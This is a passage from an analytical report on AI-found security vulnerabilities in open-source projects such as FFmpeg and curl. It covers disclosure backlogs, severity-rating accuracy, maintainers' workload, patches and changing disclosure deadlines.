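Since April, several developers have reported that tools that don't use Mythos can also find the H.264 flaw. One tool worked from the compiled program, without the source code, and used an older Claude model on a budget of under $12. This might suggest that different AI systems tend to find the same bugs, and so will run out of new ones in FFmpeg together.

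It is weak evidence for that, because it was already public knowledge that the H.264 decoder had a flaw and roughly how it worked. The developer of the $12 tool told it to look for memory errors in the H.264 code, so it didn't have to search FFmpeg's hundreds of other parsers. Its first attempt failed to connect the steps, and the developer improved its rules before trying again. The second attempt identified the collision between the slice number and the marker but didn't confirm it by running the program.

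A tool's developer can keep making changes like these until the tool finds a known flaw, but has no such stopping point when the flaw is unknown. Developers whose tools never find the flaw are also less likely to write about the attempt. If a model finished training after April, its training data may include Anthropic's explanation.

AISLE's comparisons with Mythos have some of the same problems. The company reports that a small model, 600 times cheaper to run, matched Mythos on the flaws that Anthropic had publicised in FreeBSD, an operating system. It also tested cheap models on 95 published flaws that AI had found in eight projects, and they found more than five times as many as older rule-based scanners did. These results suggest that models weaker than the strongest can recognise many of the bugs Mythos found, which matters for attackers with little money. But they don't show how many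 undiscovered bugs the cheap models would find in FFmpeg.

Collisions before publication are better evidence of real overlap. The OpenSSL case would qualify if Anthropic's model found the flaw before AISLE's fix became public, because then neither company could have learned of it from the other. A proper estimate of the overlap would need many such cases and a count of the flaws that only one company found.

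### What a fair comparison would need

The public record probably makes AI's yield look steadier than it is. A company that finds 21 flaws in FFmpeg has reason to announce them, but one that finds nothing may not report the search. Even if half of the later searches failed, the rest could still produce regular announcements. Better models and bigger budgets could also hide a decline in how many flaws an older model would find per dollar.

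Suppose a model finds 40 flaws in FFmpeg in April and developers fix them all. In October, a newer model finds 30 more with the same amount of computing. The yield has fallen by a quarter, but the reason is unclear. Running the April model again in October would help to explain it:

| Flaws the April model finds in October | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 5 | The old model is nearly exhausted, and most of the October finds come from the newer model's ability |
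| 28 | FFmpeg still has many flaws that the old model can find, and the newer model has added little |

In either case, FFmpeg's users would see 30 new flaws in October. But in the first case, the next few searches would probably find far fewer unless someone built a better model. In the second, even the old model could keep finding flaws for a while.

Some of the October flaws might also be in code that developers had added since April. Reviewers would have to check when each flaw entered the code, or the testers could run both models on a copy of FFmpeg saved before the April search. But the newer model may have read about the flaws that developers fixed, so the testers would have to exclude any flaw that was public before that model's training ended.

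Both searches would also have to cover the same parts of FFmpeg, with the same tools for running the program and confirming a crash. Otherwise one could find more bugs just because it included the network code. It would be better to give both searches the same amount of computing than the same budget, because the price of running a model tends to fall. The same people should review all the findings without knowing which model made them, and count each underlying bug once.

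Anthropic's several hundred runs of Mythos on FFmpeg may already provide enough data for a simpler test. If Carlini and colleagues published how many of those runs found each bug, anyone could see how close Mythos was to finding all the bugs it could. If most of the bugs turned up in dozens of runs, a few hundred more runs would probably have found little, but if most turned up only once, Mythos had yet to find most of the bugs it could.

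## Where reports wait: finders' queues and maintainers' queues

The disclosure backlog can keep growing even if AI is finding fewer bugs than it used to. Each day it gains the bugs that people find and loses the ones they fix:

backlog tonight = backlog this morning + bugs found today − bugs fixed today

If finders add 20 bugs a day and maintainers fix five, the backlog grows by 15 a day. If finders then add only 10 a day, the backlog still grows by five a day. It shrinks only when finders add fewer bugs than maintainers fix.

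A bug waits first with the finder, who has to check it and write a report, and then with the maintainer, who has to understand it and fix it. Suppose a company finds 30 bugs a day and reports ten, and maintainers fix four. The company's queue grows by 20 a day and the maintainers' queue by six. If the company hires enough people to report 20 a day, its queue grows by only ten, but the maintainers' queue grows by 16, and users still get four fixes a day. If the maintainers could fix 25 a day, the same hiring would double fixes from ten a day to 20.

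### Anthropic's two queues

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public tally listed 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009 valid. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of those reports and patched 629. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97.

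| | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

Over those 164 days, maintainers received between six and seven reports for every one they patched. The number of unpatched reports rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

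Anthropic's own queue is longer. About 28,000 candidates had neither gone through outside review nor been sent straight to a maintainer. Up to 4,100 more had passed outside review, but no firm had reported them, though some were duplicates. Anthropic says it and the firms have confirmed many bugs they haven't yet had the capacity to report. In May, it counted 827 that it rated high or critical in severity.

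New candidates also keep arriving. The total grew by only about 3,000 between May and late August but by nearly 12,000 from late August to November, so the summer slowdown didn't happen because Anthropic had run out of candidates.

Most of the findings are therefore still with Anthropic. More reviewers wouldn't necessarily get users many more fixes, because maintainers as a group already receive far more reports than they patch. Extra reviewers would help mainly if they saved maintainers work or reported bugs to projects with time to fix them.

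The averages don't show which projects those are. With 629 patches across 680 projects, the average project has patched less than one bug, but some have patched many. The cryptography library wolfSSL, the remote-desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice account for more than a third of the about 95 CVE records that Anthropic lists publicly. None of those records is for FFmpeg, although its developers have fixed at least ten of Anthropic's findings, so CVEs are a poor way to tell which projects are keeping up.

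### How much of the gap is real

Some of the gap between reports and patches is ordinary delay. In May, most reports were still early in their 90-day disclosure window. Delay can't explain most of the gap in November, because the 1,596 findings reported by 22 May were all more than five months old by then. Even if all 629 patches were for those findings, 967 would still have been unpatched.

The true number of reports waiting is probably somewhat lower. Some maintainers fix a bug without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to use Claude to look for the patch, and it expects to miss some of these patches. Other reports don't need a patch, such as the duplicates that Anthropic removed from its totals in November. If the May total also contained duplicates, Anthropic has reported slightly more than 21 new findings a day since May.

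"Valid" has a broad meaning too. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because the faulty code is hard to reach. A firm can confirm that a bug is real, but it may not know what the project's maintainers regard as a security problem. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of the program's impact, though a slow one.

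Maintainers had replied to about seven in ten reports, and at least 3,000 of those they had answered remained unpatched. Some of the replies may have been refusals to fix the bug, but unread reports can't explain most of the queue.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports, almost two-thirds, directly to maintainers without outside review. In some cases the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Sending reports directly gets them out of Anthropic's queue sooner but leaves the checking to maintainers. If an outside firm would have rejected one report in 17, as the overall review figures suggest, about 190 of the direct reports were false alarms. The actual rate could be higher or lower, since Anthropic doesn't choose at random which reports skip review.

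### Sorting by severity

A long queue does less harm if maintainers fix the most dangerous bugs first. By May, they had patched 75 of the 530 findings that Anthropic rated high or critical (about 14%) and 22 of the nearly 1,100 less serious ones (about 2%). They were therefore patching serious bugs at about seven times the rate of minor ones, so minor bugs probably make up a growing share of the queue.

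Sorting the queue this way requires correct severity ratings. Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of outside firms for 1,868 findings, using four grades from low to critical. The ratings matched exactly in 88% of cases and were at most one grade apart in 98%.

The agreement is much weaker for the bugs Claude considered most urgent. Of the 302 it rated critical, the firms agreed on only 170. They lowered 110 to high, eight to medium and 14 to low. A maintainer who fixed everything Claude called critical first would spend almost half of that effort on bugs that an outside expert would have rated lower. The firms also raised five findings from low or medium to critical, which anyone who dealt only with Claude's top two grades would have missed.

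Anthropic says the firms tend to give lower ratings because they consider how each project judges severity. Maintainers can't rely on one set of ratings for every project, and each extra reviewer who adjusts a rating further delays the report.

### Ten bugs in FFmpeg

Anthropic's ten published FFmpeg cards include dates, so most of the waiting time can be attributed to either Anthropic or FFmpeg.

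| Flaw | Logged by Anthropic | Sent to FFmpeg | Patched | Days before sending | Days from sending to patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPEG-TS demuxer | After the patch | 12 March | 15 March | Unknown | 3 |
| Dirac decoder | 24 March | 8 May | 15 May | 45 | 7 |
| GoToMeeting decoder | 24 March | 10 May | 19 May | 47 | 9 |
| Subtitle muxer | 24 March | 10 May | 19 May | 47 | 9 |
| TiVo demuxer | 24 March | 13 May | 16 June | 50 | 34 |
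| FastAudio decoder | 26 March | 28 May | 5 June | 63 | 8 |
| On2 AVC decoder | 26 March | 28 May | 9 June | 63 | 12 |
| AGM decoder | 24 March | 28 May | 11 June | 65 | 14 |
| DHAV demuxer | 24 March | 28 May | 11 June | 65 | 14 |
| PSXC decoder | 26 March | 28 May | 16 June | 63 | 19 |

The nine bugs with usable dates spent an average of 56 days with Anthropic and its partners and then 14 days with FFmpeg, so four-fifths of the delay was on the finder's side. The slowest repair, to the TiVo demuxer, took less time than the shortest wait before a bug was reported, which was for the Dirac bug. At least for these bugs, faster checking and reporting would have led to earlier fixes.

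The real wait on the finder's side may have been longer. Anthropic's records for FastAudio and the other eight bugs show that the company logged six of them within 14 minutes on 24 March and the other three within nine minutes two days later. Claude is unlikely to have found them that close together, so someone probably uploaded earlier findings in batches. Anthropic logged the MPEG-TS bug two months after FFmpeg had fixed it, so log dates can be much later than the events they record.

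Sending reports in batches can also make a maintainer look slower. FFmpeg received five of the reports on 28 May and patched them on 5, 9, 11, 11 and 16 June. If one person fixes five bugs in turn and spends three days on each, the last is fixed after 15 days, although its repair took only three. The PSXC bug was patched last, after 19 days, and may have spent most of that time waiting behind the other four. According to Anthropic, FFmpeg acknowledged the report on the day it arrived.

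Waiting behind other reports doesn't explain the delay in fixing the TiVo bug as well. FFmpeg acknowledged the report after six days but took another 28 to patch the bug, after first fixing four bugs that were reported later. The developers may have put it aside because an outside firm had lowered Anthropic's severity rating from high to medium. But the firm also gave a medium rating to the subtitle bug Anthropic reported, and FFmpeg fixed that one in nine days.

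The fastest repair, to the MPEG-TS demuxer, took three days. Anthropic had sent a proposed patch with the report, but the bug was also only about three months old, in code someone had recently worked on. FFmpeg's developers chose a different fix, so the patch may have helped mostly by showing exactly where the mistake was.

These times are probably better than FFmpeg's average, because repaired bugs are overrepresented on Anthropic's published cards. All ten bugs on the FFmpeg cards have patches, compared with 12% of all the bugs Anthropic has reported. When Anthropic launched its public list in May, it named a bug's project only after maintainers had fixed the bug. An FFmpeg report that nobody had touched since March might not yet have a public card, and Anthropic doesn't say how many open FFmpeg reports it has.

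Anthropic's estimate in May that maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious bug probably has the same problem. Suppose a project receives 100 reports, fixes ten of them in two weeks each and never opens the other 90. The average time to a patch is two weeks, but that average leaves out the 90 unopened reports. A better measure would be how many of the reports sent in one month had patches after 30, 60 and 90 days.

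FFmpeg's developers could have fixed ten bugs in about ten days at the rate Niedermayer kept up for Google, but those ten bugs weren't their whole workload. They had 57 open issues from OSS-Fuzz alone in August 2025, and depthfirst, AISLE and JFrog all sent reports in 2026. Each finder sees only its own reports, so a company may consider ten a modest number when three others have already sent ten that month.

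### What a report costs curl

Maintainers rarely publish detailed figures on the reports they receive, but Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, does. Curl is an open-source tool and library for transferring data over networks, with billions of installations. In September 2025 it was receiving three or four vulnerability reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). By April 2026 the average was one every 20 hours, according to his weekly email, *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. In May the rate was double that of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024 (*curl up 2026 summary*, 2026).

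Then it rose again. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* describes how he set aside a Saturday to catch up on reports, but about ten new ones a day arrived over that weekend and the following days. He spent most of the week on them.

Each report takes hours or days to assess, according to the slides for Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (6 October 2026). At four hours each, ten reports a day would take 280 hours a week, which is full-time work for seven people. The curl security team had seven members in September 2025, when assessing its reports at four hours each would have taken about 14 hours a week in total. Ten a day was a peak, but several weeks at that rate would leave the team with a backlog that could take months to clear.

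According to Stenberg's slides, higher-quality reports take longer to process, though the fix is usually quick once the curl team has confirmed the problem. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report that describes a nonexistent function. A report with a working demonstration takes longer because it may be right about what the code does but wrong that an attacker could use it, and to find out, the maintainer has to think about how people actually use curl. Maintainers also spend some of this time recognising duplicates, because several people run the same tools on curl.

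A year earlier, the main problem was fabricated reports. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk in which Stenberg described a stream of low-quality AI reports, along with some AI findings that other tools had missed. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports. The bounty was meant to pay skilled people for their time, but once AI could write a plausible report in minutes, the bounty also rewarded people for sending in guesses.

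Ending the bounty didn't reduce the number of reports for long. By October, curl had received hundreds within a few months, and AI had been involved in every one (Stenberg, *ignore the slop*, 2026). Stenberg also wrote that fabricated reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Removing the money may have discouraged people who were guessing, but AI models were improving during the same months, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. People will clearly send curl many good reports without being paid.

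### Forty-five reports in one email

At the end of October, curl joined the Anthropic scanning service that also sent radare2 its 372 reports. On 5 November, one automated email brought 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. In Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), he published the team's verdicts on the 45:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
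| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The "completely wrong" report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability that it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing, close to the 94% of reviewed findings that outside firms judge valid across all projects. But only 11% described vulnerabilities by curl's standards, so Anthropic could reasonably call nearly all the reports right while curl called nearly all of them wrong. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability.

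The curl team had also recently raised its standard for accepting a low-severity vulnerability, which would have lowered the 11%. In this batch, 80% of the reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of other reports in 2026. Many of the problems depended on unlikely combinations of settings, and no user had ever run into them.

Thirteen days after the email, the team had dealt with all but 11 of the 41 bugs. That is a good rate for a small project, but the work took up much of the team's time. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a very long report and write the fix.

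Stenberg's slides quote an estimate by the security company Contrast Security that compares the cost of generating findings with the cost of checking them. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having a security engineer spend half an hour on each would cost $128,000. That is about nine cents to generate a finding and $36 to check it, a ratio of about 1 to 400. The company unrealistically assumed that someone would check every finding by hand, and it may have an interest in making cheap scans look expensive. But even a team that checked only one finding in 50 would spend about eight times as much on checking as on the scan.

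Fixing bugs in curl can also lead to more reports. Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that when the project announces new CVEs and their fixes, many researchers give them to AI systems and ask for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. pancake did much the same with radare2's bugs. The simple backlog formula treats finding and fixing as independent, but if every ten fixes lead to three new reports, fixing ten bugs shortens the queue by only seven.

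### How curl tried to shorten its queue

Stenberg wrote that by October all of curl's main maintainers were overloaded, and that he expected no relief for at least several months. From 26 October, the project asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities on its public bug tracker, and only high and critical ones privately. More than 90% of recent reports had been below high severity.

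The team hoped that outsiders would help assess reports, check fixes and write advisories. Stenberg acknowledged that a public report takes just as much work, and that attackers get slightly longer to use a flaw before users can install the fix. He accepted that risk because the flaws were minor. He thought it unlikely that anyone would post a serious one publicly by mistake, since researchers almost never understate their findings.

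The curl project couldn't ignore minor vulnerabilities, because the CVE system has an appeals process. If curl refuses to assign a CVE to a real vulnerability, somebody else can assign one, and curl's users will then ask about it. Stenberg therefore wanted to reject more of the reports that described no realistic harm. Rejecting them shortens the queue without anyone having to fix or document anything.

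The maintainers also have more help. In Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, he wrote that curl would merge code from more authors in 2026 than in any earlier year, many of them newcomers using AI. But someone on the team still reviews every change, so new contributors also add to the maintainers' work. In October the project had limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

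In April, Stenberg had wanted to handle reports as soon as they arrived, to avoid a backlog. The same December email says that Anthropic's scanner had sent 25 more findings, all low in severity, and that the team had postponed them all until after the next release, which was four days away. A wait of a few days does no harm with bugs this minor, but curl now has a queue by choice, and how long a report waits in it depends partly on when in the release cycle it arrives.

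Curl can still move quickly when a bug is serious. It had published only two high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021 when it received a report of another in autumn 2026. The team moved its next release forward by a few weeks to fix it, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). The report came from Anthropic, and it was why Stenberg thought the scanning service worth joining (*[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*). A project that had stopped reading AI reports to save time would have missed this one.

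### From the patch to the user

Anthropic counts a bug as patched once its maintainers have made a fix, and warns that users may not have installed the fix. One of its descriptions of this stage requires the fix to have been released, but the glossary requires only that a patch has "landed", which for FFmpeg means that it is in the development version. Most people use FFmpeg through a release, a Linux distribution or another program, and have to wait for that to include the fix.

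The MPEG-TS bug needed none of these steps because it had never reached a release, so the patch fully resolved it in three days. Finding a bug before release saves far more time than the table of repair dates shows, because nobody has to backport the fix and users never have to install it.

Older bugs take more work to fix. One flaw in the ADX decoder affected every version from 4.4 to 8.1.2, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-63444 · FFmpeg · Ffmpeg* (2026), so five years of releases may need the same fix. FFmpeg's developers don't maintain all of them, and anyone using an abandoned one has to upgrade or apply the patch themselves. The code around the flaw may also have changed since 2021, in which case a patch for the newest version won't apply to the oldest one.

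Curl supplies security fixes for three older versions. For its October release, the team had a record 24 vulnerabilities to fix, and Stenberg spent part of that week copying the fixes to the older versions (*[Daniel's week] October 9, 2026*). For the December release he had 43 patches to copy, which meant up to 129 changes if every version needed every patch. He wrote that making a release is more work than it used to be, mostly because of the CVEs and this copying. The copying grows with the number of bugs fixed, so fixing bugs faster creates a longer queue of patches to copy.

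Linux distributions then have their own queues. Debian still had 42 flaws open a week after FFmpeg 9.1 came out, and Ubuntu took until September to issue a notice for flaws that AISLE had announced in July and August. Anthropic would count such bugs as patched throughout that time, though people who install FFmpeg from those distributions were still running the faulty code.

Many copies of FFmpeg don't come from a distribution. JFrog's *PixelSmash critical FFmpeg vulnerability turns media files into weapons* lists home media servers, such as Jellyfin and Plex, and large video-conversion services, such as AWS MediaConvert. Linux desktops also use FFmpeg to make video thumbnails, so it may process a downloaded file before the user opens it. A cloud company can update its servers in an afternoon, but a home media server may keep running an old copy until its owner upgrades it.

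Anthropic published the ten cards two to five months after the corresponding patches, which gave careful users plenty of time to update before a full description appeared. But FFmpeg's patches are public as soon as they land, so attackers watching the source code could have studied them from the first day, while Debian, the makers of media players and the owners of home servers were still deciding when to install them.

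## Who should write the fix, and how long they should have

The quarrel between bug finders and maintainers became public in autumn 2025, over a bug that FFmpeg had already fixed. Google's Big Sleep had found a flaw in the decoder for Smush, a video format from LucasArts games. Google's report was dated 21 August. Niedermayer (2025) wrote a fix the same day in *ff-tmp-sanm-unhack* and credited Big Sleep.

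Ten weeks later, FFmpeg's account on X posted that the patch concerned the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a game from 1995. FFmpeg's developers called the finding "CVE slop", according to It's FOSS. They asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to run AI on "people's hobby code" and expect volunteers to fix what it found. Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google* summed up their demand as "Fund Us or Stop Sending Bugs". PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that they objected mainly to getting reports without patches, so patches would also have helped.

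They also disliked a policy that Google's Project Zero had introduced in July. Willis (2025) wrote that within about a week of reporting a flaw, Google would publish the name of the project and product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day window would end. It would publish the technical details only after 90 days, or 30 days after a fix if the fix came within the 90 days. Jacobs's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* said that Google had to disclose the vulnerabilities themselves within a week, which would have been much more dangerous.

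Willis wanted to warn companies that build products on other people's code, because they are often slow to pick up fixes. Many such companies use FFmpeg. But they can't tell from the notice which part of FFmpeg is faulty, so they can't switch off the right decoder and can only watch for a fix.

The 90-day deadline made no difference to the Smush bug, because Niedermayer fixed it on the first day. FFmpeg's objection makes more sense as a complaint about total workload. Google sent several reports in August and September, most of them low or medium in severity, according to PiunikaWeb, when FFmpeg already had dozens of open OSS-Fuzz issues and a late release.

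Google's side had good arguments too. The bug was real, and Google had made sure others could reproduce it. In the Hacker News thread *FFmpeg Dealing with a Security Researcher*, one commenter called it "a great bug report". Another pointed out that Google hadn't asked anyone for a fix and FFmpeg could have left the bug open. According to Jacobs, Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard argued that publishing information about vulnerabilities serves the public. He also thought such quarrels were more likely to drive sponsors away than attract them.

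Google has sent FFmpeg work, but it has also helped by running OSS-Fuzz for free and contributing code. According to one commenter, Google also paid bounties for up to three FFmpeg fixes a month, a limit FFmpeg was already reaching. None of this gave the volunteers more time in August, though, and a project can't easily ignore a report that Google will publish in 90 days.

### Can an attacker use a 1995 codec?

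An attacker can exploit the Smush flaw only in a copy of FFmpeg that includes the decoder. In the Hacker News thread, one commenter said ancient game codecs were off by default. Another listed the codecs in Ubuntu's copy of FFmpeg and found the LucasArts format among them.

The second commenter was right. FFmpeg's build script includes the project's own decoders by default. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-59734* page also lists the flaw as unfixed in its FFmpeg packages for releases from 16.04 to 25.10, so the decoder for an obscure format was present on many ordinary computers.

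The victim didn't have to own the game either. Red Hat's *Bug 2401800 (CVE-2025-59734)* (2025) rates the flaw as high severity and notes FFmpeg could trigger it just by checking whether a file was in this format. Someone on X asked whether a Smush file disguised as a kitten video would be dangerous to play. Red Hat's description suggests it would have been, but FFmpeg's account replied by asking whether volunteers should have to fix Google's AI-generated reports.

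The number of people who use a format legitimately is a poor guide to how dangerous its decoder is, although FFmpeg's developers were right that hardly anyone plays *Rebel Assault II*.

Ubuntu marked most of the affected releases "ignored" because the changes were "too intrusive", so users of those releases could still have the flaw long after Niedermayer's fix. A patch from Google for the newest version would have saved him some work in August but wouldn't have helped those users. They needed a smaller patch that was safe to add to an old release, and neither side in the quarrel offered to write one.

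### What a patch saves

FFmpeg was much happier with Anthropic in April 2026. Its account on X complained that many companies talk about supporting open source but rarely send code, then said that Anthropic had sent "real patches". PiunikaWeb reports that when someone asked why FFmpeg wasn't angry about sloppy AI submissions, the account answered, "Because the patches appear to be written by humans."

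The two cases also differ in that Anthropic's best-known finding was in H.264, which FFmpeg's developers care about far more than Smush. But AI found the bugs in both cases, so the developers' warmer reaction to Anthropic suggests they objected less to AI than to being handed all the work.

Maintainers still have work to do when the person reporting a bug supplies a patch. The researcher who reported the bug in the MPEG-TS demuxer called the fix "pretty clear" in the message reproduced in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-CEP8Y9M0*. His patch would have discarded the damaged video packet, but FFmpeg's developers kept the packet and marked it as corrupt.

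Both versions fix the memory error. Which is better depends on whether someone with a damaged recording would rather lose the damaged part or see it with errors, and a sanitizer can't test that. The proposed patch probably still saved time by locating the mistake.

The maintainer of radare2, pancake, had a similar experience with many more patches. Anthropic's scanner sent proposed fixes with its 372 reports, and he wrote that the bugs were real but the patches often needed reworking. Some fixed the symptom but not the cause. Others didn't account for design decisions that mattered to the fix, or left similar bugs in nearby code unfixed. "Choosing the right fix still requires understanding how the code is supposed to work," he wrote.

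Barbato made the first of these complaints in 2013, about human-written fixes. Anyone who mainly wants to stop a particular crash is likely to write that sort of patch, and so is an AI system that checks its work by rerunning the crashing file.

AI can still speed up repair a great deal when the person directing it knows the code. pancake used several AI tools to fix about 200 of the 372 findings in four days, and reviewed and tested much of the work by hand. That is about 50 a day, compared with Niedermayer's one a day during Google's first campaign. The two rates aren't closely comparable, because pancake started from clear reports and proposed patches, and presumably dealt with many related bugs together. His employer, the security company NowSecure, had also agreed to give him a couple of weeks away from his usual duties for the job.

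The share of AI-written patches that maintainers accept is harder to determine. Google DeepMind announced in October 2025 that CodeMender, its AI agent for repairing vulnerabilities, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. People reviewed each fix before sending it. Those 72 could be most of the patches CodeMender wrote or a small fraction of them, so they don't give an acceptance rate. A simple rate would also be misleading, because it would count Anthropic's MPEG-TS patch as a failure even though it was useful.

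Testing catches some bad patches. On the Openwall mailing lists, Jeff (2026) warned that a project using AI to find and triage bugs needs a comprehensive set of tests, including inputs that the program should reject. FFmpeg has many tests, but they don't cover every part of every old format. Niedermayer had no sample file for the part of the OSQ decoder that he repaired in 2025, so an AI-written patch for that code could have passed every available test and still broken the decoding of some recordings.

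### Money, consent and volume

FFmpeg's first demand was for money, which would let someone who already knows the code spend more time on it. FFmpeg's *Donations* page lists bug fixing as one use for donations, and people can also give directly to individual developers. India's FLOSS/fund gave the project $100,000.

At the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues assumed for expert checking, $100,000 would buy 400 to 1,000 hours, or roughly 10 to 25 weeks of one person's full-time work. The companies that depend on FFmpeg could easily afford several such people, but finding them would be hard. Few people understand both security and a 1995 game format, and some of those who do may have become volunteers so that nobody could give them deadlines.

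Some readers of Jacobs's article thought that FFmpeg's developers should charge companies for a licence if they wanted to be paid, but the developers won't offer it on proprietary terms, even for payment. Another reader proposed charging anyone who files a report a fee based on the bug's severity. This would discourage careless reports, but it would also discourage a student who had found a serious flaw, and it wouldn't stop attackers, who wouldn't file a report anyway.

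Anthropic's October 2026 scanner, OSS Scanner, sends reports that no person has reviewed to projects that opt in (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Curl and radare2 both joined. Maintainers can wait to apply until they have time to deal with the results, though pancake, who maintains radare2, applied straight after the announcement and had to find the time once the reports arrived.

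The weakness of this approach is that attackers don't ask for consent. A project whose maintainers have no spare time is also the least likely to apply, though it may have the most unfixed bugs. FFmpeg's own rules are stricter. Its security page already called for an easy-to-use test case and ruled out automated submissions, as shown by a change that Niedermayer (2026) proposed in June in *web/security*. These rules keep out low-effort reports but could also keep out correct ones.

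Finders can limit the volume themselves. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to agreeing on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings, except for flaws that attackers are already using. Anthropic holds the remaining findings in the meantime. If one of them is serious, the delay spares the maintainer but leaves users exposed to a flaw they don't know about and so can't protect themselves from.

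A limit agreed with one finder doesn't bind the others either. If five companies each agree to send FFmpeg ten reports a month, it still receives 50. Rclone, a program for copying files to and from cloud storage, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and then more than 40 in one month. Its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, said about three-quarters of them contained something worth looking at (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). Accepting only the first ten could therefore have meant missing more than 20 useful reports.

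### Fewer decoders, or safer ones

FFmpeg could remove old codecs, which would avoid many reports about them. It could also leave them out of the default build, so that only people who want them accept the risk. GStreamer already sorts its plug-ins into groups called "base", "good", "bad" and "ugly". A Hacker News commenter proposed that FFmpeg warn users before opening a file in an obscure format.

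Removing these codecs would conflict with the FFmpeg developers' goal of playing every video file ever made. Somebody with a video from an old game or a discontinued camera may have no other way to open it. Moving the codecs out of the default build would be a reasonable compromise, but Linux distributions might turn them back on because their users expect FFmpeg to open everything. This compromise also wouldn't have prevented the H.264 flaw, since no general-purpose player could leave H.264 out.

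Isolation works for popular codecs too. In 2014, Jurczyk and Coldwind recommended it for anyone who had to open untrusted files before FFmpeg was "fuzz clean". A reader of their announcement asked whether any open-source media project was fuzz clean. One commenter in the 2025 thread argued that fixing these bugs one at a time was somewhat pointless after several decades of trying, because there are now lightweight ways to isolate a program.

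Isolation is practical for a company that converts uploads on its own servers. It is harder for FFmpeg to provide for everyone, because FFmpeg is a library that runs inside other people's programs on many operating systems, each of which isolates programs differently. It is also easy to isolate the wrong step. In the case of the Smush flaw, a service that used FFmpeg to identify a file before passing it to an isolated decoder would have run the faulty code outside the protection.

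Rewriting the parsers in a memory-safe language such as Rust would prevent most of the damage from this type of bug. In the invented caption format, even if the programmer forgot to compare the stated length of 200 with the five letters available, a Rust program would normally do so and stop with an error. The attacker could still crash the program but couldn't read or overwrite neighbouring memory.

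FFmpeg has around 1.6 million lines of code, though, and a rewrite could introduce new mistakes or lose support for odd files that the old code happened to handle. Some of its speed-critical code is in assembly language, which a compiler can't check in this way. The obscure formats would be easier to convert because speed matters less for them. But they have the fewest users, test files and interested developers, so someone would probably have to pay for the work. AI could reduce that cost, although developers would still need to review thousands of lines instead of a short patch.

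### Giving up on secrecy

Nick Wellnhofer tried a different way of reducing the pressure. He maintained libxml2, a library for reading XML files that all the major web browsers use. In 2025 he stopped honouring embargoes, which are agreements to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready or a set date arrives. He would treat security reports like other bugs, making them public at once and fixing them when he had time.

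Wellnhofer had been spending hours on security reports without pay. PiunikaWeb quotes him complaining of Project Zero "breathing down the necks of volunteers". Ending embargoes freed him from other people's deadlines and from having to work in secret, but the reported bugs still needed fixing. He later resigned and said he would stop maintaining libxml2 in December. According to Jacobs, he blamed the volume of minor reports and the lack of pay.

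FFmpeg's developers say that similar pressure drove away one of their most brilliant engineers. People leave projects for many reasons, so we can't infer from these two cases how often reports cause resignations. But a project with few experienced maintainers can lose more of its capacity to fix bugs from one resignation than it gains from a year of donated patches.

Others have questioned embargoes because AI makes them less effective. Jeremy Stanley, who handles vulnerabilities for open-source projects, asked on an Openwall list in April 2026 whether he should assume that anyone could rediscover a flaw found with a language model. If so, keeping the flaw secret would achieve little. One reply distinguished between flaws that a small model can find on a home computer and those that take Anthropic a great deal of computing to find.

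Stanley (2026) later listed the objection that public models are slow and expensive, so saying that others could find the same flaw is like saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. He still advised his colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary, and urged them to be careful about using shared AI services to write fixes for flaws that were still secret.

### Thirty days or ninety

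A long disclosure window gives a volunteer time to wait for a free weekend, look for old sample files and prepare patches for earlier releases. But Google and Anthropic both announced shorter windows in November 2026. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) set out Project Zero's new schedule, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later.

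| Policy | Details published if nobody fixes the flaw | Details published if a fix is available on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, before 13 November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 40 |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | Day 90 | Day 55 |
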